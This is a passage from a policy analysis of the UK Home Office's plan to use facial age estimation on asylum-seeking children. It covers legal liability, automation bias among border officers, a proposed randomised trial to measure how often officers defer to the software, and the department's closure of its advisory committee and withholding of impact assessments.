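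The department is in a stronger position than the police were, because it has tested for bias. But it now knows that the best software in its evaluation made much larger errors for people from Sub-Saharan Africa, so its lawyers would have to show how it responded. The duty requires a public body to examine the problem rigorously and with an open mind, but lets it decide how much weight to give each consideration. The Home Office could therefore knowingly buy software with unequal error rates and still comply, if it had properly considered the consequences and what it could do about them. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether it has done so while the impact assessments remain unpublished.

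Winning on this ground might stop or delay the use of the software. It would not by itself entitle the boy to damages.

### Whether the officer takes the blame

Given these cases, someone would probably be legally liable, but the officers could still take the blame for a system that other people designed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the system's reputation and the people behind it.

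In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents that call for officials to oversee algorithms. Most research on how people use algorithms suggests that people cannot oversee them reliably. Green concludes that the policies give governments false confidence in faulty tools and let agencies and vendors shift accountability onto front-line staff.

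The plan for the border partly fits this description. The officers did not choose the software or the cut-off, and cannot find out why it estimated the boy's age at 21. They may also have little time, and EIN reports that inspectors found officers applying the "significantly over 18" threshold inconsistently. The Home Office says the software does not overrule human judgement, so officers are supposed to catch its errors, but this assurance does not show that they can.

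Green's survey shows what the policies require but does not measure how often agencies have blamed their staff when something went wrong. The available evidence from the border suggests they seldom do, since managers who see little to learn from overturned findings are unlikely to be punishing the officers who made them. The greater danger may be that nobody accepts responsibility, because the department can blame the officers' judgement and the officers can blame the estimate.

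The Home Office can fairly reply that a named officer who must state reasons gives the boy's lawyer something specific to challenge, such as a failure to consider what a social worker said. Without that officer, the lawyer would have to dispute an average error rate. The department can also point out that it remains liable for unlawful detention whichever tool its staff used, so it can't make a junior officer pay the damages.

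The officers can refuse to find that someone is an adult whenever they think he might be a child, and they deserve some blame if they ignore clear signs that he is one. They deserve less if nobody told them that the software often overestimates the ages of boys like him. In that case, the officials who knew and did not tell them are more to blame, even though their names are not on his file.

Green wants governments to keep human oversight and would allow some algorithms. Green proposes that before using one, an agency should justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval. The Home Office has not promised to let anyone outside the department veto its plan.

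### The incentive to follow the estimate

Even if managers rarely blame officers now, a recorded estimate could change that, because it would make some mistakes look worse than others in hindsight.

| Estimate | Officers' decision | Mistake, if they are wrong | What the file shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Adult | A child is placed with adults | They agreed with the software |
| High | Child | An adult is placed with children | They rejected the estimate |
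| Low | Adult | A child is placed with adults | They rejected the estimate |
| Low | Child | An adult is placed with children | They agreed with the software |

An officer who mainly wants to avoid criticism would follow the estimate every time. Following a low estimate would often protect a child. A high estimate would discourage officers from giving the benefit of the doubt, because they would have to explain why they had let a man estimated at 24 live with children. The two mistakes in which officers agreed with the software would be easier to excuse, though they do as much harm as the others.

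There is no direct evidence that border officers would face more blame for rejecting an estimate, and the closest evidence comes from medicine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults a story in which a doctor accepted or rejected a computer's advice and the patient came to harm. When the computer had recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual treatment, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment had no similar advantage.

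That supports the worry only in part. People did treat agreement with the computer as an excuse, but they also cared whether the doctor had followed normal practice. For a border officer, normal practice is to treat someone as a child when in doubt. An officer who did so despite a high age estimate could cite the Home Office's own instructions as a defence, if managers accepted that defence.

The department could strengthen that defence by stating in the new guidance that officers need no special justification for giving someone the benefit of the doubt despite a high estimate. It could also judge officers on their accuracy over many cases rather than on whether they disagreed with the software in a case that went wrong. That kind of accountability reduced automation bias in the flight experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. If officers expected managers to question them only about departing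 from the estimate, they would have a reason to follow it.

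## How to test whether the officer or the estimate decides

To judge officers on their accuracy over many cases, managers would need to know what each officer thought before seeing the estimate and how old the person turned out to be. The same information would do much to settle the main dispute, which is whether officers will make the decision, as the Home Office predicts, or follow the software, as its critics predict. Both predictions are about officers' behaviour, so anyone with good records of enough decisions could check them.

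### What to record in each case

Officers already write down their reasons for an adult finding and who countersigned it. For every person whose photograph the software analyses, the Home Office would also need to keep:

- each officer's own view, and how sure the officer is, locked before the estimate appears
- the photograph, the software version, the cut-off and the estimate exactly as the officer saw it
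- the final decision, with the officer's reasons for keeping or changing the first view
- the time the officer spent on the case before and after seeing the estimate
- the age that a council, the National Age Assessment Board or a reliable document later established.

If the first view is not locked, an officer could edit it to match the final decision, perhaps without meaning to deceive. The officer's confidence matters because the rules treat "unsure" as "child". An officer who moves from unsure to "significantly over 18" after reading an estimate of 23 may feel that the software only confirmed a suspicion, but the change means the claimant loses a place in local authority care.

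Interview length is harder to interpret, since a short interview may just mean that the claimant was obviously an adult. But if officers regularly stop asking questions after a high estimate and carry on after a low one, the estimate is affecting how much they find out.

Good records can also help an organisation in court. LOTI describes an Austrian ruling in which record keeping was one of the controls that weighed against calling a process solely automated. The others included training advisers to make independent assessments and having staff routinely scrutinise the results. Controls like these allow officials to disagree with a system, but finding out whether they do requires counting how often they disagree.

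### The switch rate

The most useful number to calculate is the switch rate, which is how often the final decision follows the estimate when the officer's recorded first view differed from it. In the thousand-person example, the officers' first views differed from the estimates for 368 people. If the officers switched to the estimate in 184 of those cases, the switch rate would be 50%.

The officers' final decisions would then match the estimate for 816 people, or 82%. If they had never seen the estimates, 63% of their decisions would still have matched. The 82% alone does not show how much the software influenced them. At another port, where most claimants were clearly about 14 or about 30, officers might match the software 82% of the time without seeing an estimate.

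The Home Office would need to calculate the switch rate separately for high and low estimates. In the example, the software gave a high estimate for 264 people whom the officers would have classed as children, and a low one for 104 whom they would have classed as adults. If the officers changed their decisions to match seven in ten of the high estimates and none of the low ones, the overall switch rate would still be 50%. But every switch would go against a claimant who said they were a child, and the officers would class 90 children as adults instead of 60.

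Even with separate rates, the Home Office would have to check whether officers deferred to the estimate in the right cases. In each row below, officers defer to half of the high estimates they disagree with and half of the low ones.

| When the officers give way | Children classed as adults | Adults correctly classed |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever possible, when the estimate is right | 8 | 472 |
| At random | 60 | 420 |
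| Whenever possible, when the estimate is wrong | 112 | 368 |

Officers in the top row add a lot to what the software provides, while those in the bottom row would do less harm if they ignored it. A low switch rate doesn't prove good judgement either, because an officer who rejects every estimate has a rate of zero but still makes the same mistakes as before.

In the middle row, officers decide against the estimate 184 times and are wrong in 112 of those cases. In 96 of the 112, they treated an adult as a child, often because the rules told them to give the benefit of the doubt, and in the other 16 they treated a child as an adult. A monitoring report that combined the two kinds of error would encourage officers to follow the software in the cases where the Home Office wants them to be cautious.

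### A trial with and without the estimate

An officer may change a first view for other reasons, such as a social worker's opinion or a few minutes' thought. To isolate the effect of the estimate, the Home Office would need to compare similar cases in which officers did and did not see one. It could do this with a randomised trial:

1. Staff photograph everyone whose age is in doubt and run the software, but keep the estimate hidden.
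2. Two officers meet the claimant and lock in their separate views.
3. A computer picks half of the cases at random and shows the officers the estimate. In the other half, the officers reconsider without it.
4. The officers make their final decision.
5. Social workers who know neither the estimate nor the officers' decision carry out a Merton-compliant assessment, whatever the officers decided.

If officers who saw the estimate switched to agree with it in 50% of disagreements, and officers who did not see it made the same switch in 10%, seeing the estimate would account for about 40 percentage points of the switching. Comparing the officers' final decisions with the social workers' findings would show whether seeing the estimate led to more or fewer children being classed as adults. A third group of officers could see the estimate before meeting the claimant, to test how much the order matters.

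If officers misclassify 10% of children without the estimate and 15% with it, as in the example, the trial would need about 700 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If two in five people whose age is disputed are children, the trial would need about 3,500 people in total. Officers recently made about 480 initial age decisions a month, so enrolling that many people would take a little over seven months.

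Results by sex and region would take longer. For a region that supplies a tenth of the children, the same precision would take about six years. Larger effects need fewer children. If the estimate raised that region's rate from 10% to 25%, about 100 children in each group would be enough to detect the change, and the trial could enrol them in under a year. The Home Office could therefore detect a severe problem for a group such as East African boys fairly quickly, but a trial of that length could not rule out a moderate one.

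Officers who see estimates in some cases may start to judge faces as the software does even in cases where they don't see them, which would make the two groups of cases look more alike than they should. Assigning whole shifts to one group or the other would reduce this effect but would require more cases.

### True age, lost cases and consent

The trial would rely on social workers' judgments of most people's ages, because so few people have identity documents. Random errors by social workers would make the results less precise without favouring either group. But if social workers and the software tend to misjudge the same faces, the social workers will confirm some of the software's mistakes and make it look safer than it is. The Home Office could check for this among people whose passports or birth certificates are found later, though those people may not be typical.

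The fifth step is the most expensive, but the trial would be much weaker without it. According to the figures EIN reports, about half of the people first classed as adults in late 2025 had not gone on to a full assessment, and nobody knows how many of them were children. The Helen Bamber Foundation adds that many children don't get the support they need to challenge the decision, and that some councils cannot or will not share their data. If a high estimate discouraged children from challenging a finding, a trial that followed up only those who challenged it would therefore record fewer mistakes.

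A cheaper option is to give a full assessment to a random sample of the people classed as adults. If social workers assessed 200 of them and found 15% to be children, the true share would probably be between 10% and 20%. The Home Office could do this now, before it introduces any software, and would learn more about its error rate than it can from the people who challenge its decisions.

A live trial on people who may be children also raises an ethical problem, because a child could lose a safe home if the trial shows the officer an estimate that is too high or withholds a correct low one. A 16-year-old who has just arrived by boat can hardly give free consent to that risk.

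Acting on the more protective of the officers' two views could limit the harm. Anyone they would treat as a child, either before or after seeing the estimate, would go to a council as a child. In the thousand-person example, if officers deferred to the estimate half the time when they disagreed with it, this would reduce the number of children classed as adults from 40 to 24, but 36 more adults would be classed as children. Officers might also take less care over their second answer if they knew it could only help the claimant.

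The Home Office could start with a rehearsal that puts nobody at risk. Officers would judge recorded interviews with people whose ages officials have since established. The researchers could insert wrong estimates, which would be indefensible in a live case, to see which officers noticed. But officers judging a recording know that no child will suffer if they are wrong, so a rehearsal could not replace a live trial.

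### What the Home Office has promised

The Home Office has promised trials, but has not said that they will measure officers' behaviour. In its July 2026 answer, reported by UK Parliament, it said it was testing the newly purchased algorithm and that its earlier tests on stored photographs had shown "promising performance and accuracy". Such tests can measure the software's errors, but they don't show how officers will use an estimate, because no officers take part. The live trial planned for Dover in 2027 could show this if the Home Office withholds the estimate in some cases.

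The Home Office told Lighthouse Reports that the National Physical Laboratory would independently review "testing and trial reports". A reviewer can find faults in the method and the arithmetic, but cannot add a comparison group if the trial had none. The laboratory would be most useful if it approved the design before the trial began.

The Home Office has published the laboratory's work before, including its evaluations of face recognition algorithms from Cognitec and Idemia in *Facial recognition technology tests*. According to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, police use the Cognitec product to search their national database, and the department commissioned the testing partly to understand and reduce bias. The laboratory did that testing itself. In its statement to Lighthouse Reports about age estimation, the Home Office did not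 say whether it would publish the laboratory's review.

Carrying out the Chief Inspector's recommendations could produce much of the necessary data. He asked the Home Office to define what staff must record at each stage of an initial age decision, to introduce audits and record their findings, and to break down its figures by port of entry and by who settled the dispute. The department accepted all of this, aiming to provide the data by December 2025 and to have the recording and audits in place by March 2026. It has made some progress. In July 2025 its National Age Assessment Board did not know how many assessments councils carried out, but by May 2026 the department was publishing the outcomes of second assessments. The recommendations do not cover the officer's first view or the estimate, but the department could add both to its recording standards.

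Departments must publish a record of their influential algorithmic tools. Readers could learn from it how the software works, but not how often officers follow it unless the Home Office chose to include its monitoring results. A bill that began in the House of Lords would have gone further by requiring public authorities to publish a risk assessment before using an AI system and to use systems that automatically log their activity. It passed the Lords in February 2025 but had not reached the Commons by January 2026, and the London Office of Technology and Innovation thought it unlikely to progress without government support.

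Claimants may learn more than the public guide suggests. In October 2025 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the Lords that if officers used the technology in live cases, "full information and guidance" would be available to the people undergoing it. That could mean telling a boy that the software estimated his age at 21, or only giving him a leaflet about how the software works. When asked whether the department would publish its evaluation, he promised only further updates.

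### The closure of the advisory committee

The Home Office might have had an independent statistical review of its tests by now if it had kept its Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee (AESAC). The committee learned of its closure at its last meeting, on 17 July 2025, five days before ministers announced the plan to use facial age estimation.

The minutes (AESAC, 2025) record the official reasons. Ministers had moved from biological methods to facial age estimation, and officials said the committee was set up to examine X-rays and MRI scans. Officials also found the committee's cost hard to justify after the government's spending review. The Home Office later added that facial age estimation required different fields of expertise.

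Two former committee members gave The Independent another explanation, in an article that Newswav republished. Tim Cole, a medical statistician, suspects that the department closed the committee because it "would have been quite damning" about the technology. Denise Syndercombe-Court, a forensic geneticist, believes officials feared that the committee would slow the rollout.

The cost and the change of method are believable reasons, but the argument about expertise is weaker. AESAC's *Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee* page gives its main function as advising on "the estimation of chronological age in the living", and members told officials that their original remit had named facial ageing. Evaluating error rates also requires statisticians, whichever part of the body the method examines. The department had not completely excluded the members, though, as some had discussed the internal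 test results with a Home Office biometrics official. At the last meeting, the committee agreed that the technology had advantages. None of this establishes why ministers let the committee go.

The practical loss is clearer. Members were worried about the statistics in the department's tests and asked for more detail on sample sizes. The minutes record that a member would draft a review if officials formally asked, and Cole says the department turned down his offer to write one. Members also wanted officials to explain the margin of error to ministers and to the staff who would use the software. In the leaked evaluation, one in 20 estimates for people aged 17 and a half was below 14 or above 22.5.

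Other Home Office advisers also had doubts. Members of the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group had met the biometrics team alongside AESAC members, and some expressed concerns about how the department had validated the programme, according to the group's minutes (BFEG, 2025). The group was due to continue under a new name, and officials hoped to move some AESAC members to other committees. When Angela Eagle, then the minister responsible, announced the plan, she promised that the Home Office would "continue to consult closely with experts in the field".

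### What the Home Office has withheld

The department told Lighthouse Reports that it was withholding its internal test report because officials needed a "safe space" to debate the issue without outside interference. Officials do need to discuss half-formed ideas frankly, but that is a better reason to withhold their advice to ministers than a table of error rates, which publication would not change.

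The Home Office has also not released detailed results when asked. The June open letter, in Human Rights Watch's *UK Home Office Should Halt AI Experiment on Children Seeking Asylum* (2026), requested results, broken down by age, gender and country of origin, for people whose faces had aged through trauma. In July an MP asked about error rates by ethnicity, skin tone, sex and country of origin. The Home Office replied that demographic differences were a "crucial part" of its testing but gave no rates.

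Campaigners have pressed hardest for the impact assessments. The equality impact assessment should show how the department approached its duty to check for bias, and the data protection impact assessment covers the risks of using people's personal information. The June letter complained that the department had published neither. EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation for child asylum seekers* explains that the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium wants data protection and child rights assessments, and independent validation, before any operational use. Foxglove's October appeal for the Home Secretary to publish the assessments mentions no official reason for her refusal.

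AESAC raised the subject in October 2024, when officials agreed to confirm that colleagues had approved a data protection impact assessment for the tests, according to the minutes (AESAC, 2025). When an MP asked in June 2026 how the technology might affect vulnerable children, the Home Office minister Alex Norris did not mention any assessment.

The Home Office may argue that its policy is still taking shape. The ICO accepted that argument about a different project, Strategic Facial Matching, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025). It ruled in December that the department could refuse a request for the project's data protection impact assessments under an exemption for the formulation of government policy, and that the public interest favoured withholding them. The argument should become harder to sustain once the Home Office has settled how officers will use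 age estimates, but by then it may be too late for outsiders to influence the design.

Monitoring depends on what the Home Office keeps and for how long, which the data protection assessment should explain. If the software deletes each photograph and estimate within hours to protect privacy, nobody will be able to calculate a switch rate or work out why a 16-year-old appeared to be 23. If the department keeps them for years, it will hold a large collection of children's faces. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the estimate and the officer's first view until the person's age is settled, and to keep the photograph for the same period under tighter control.
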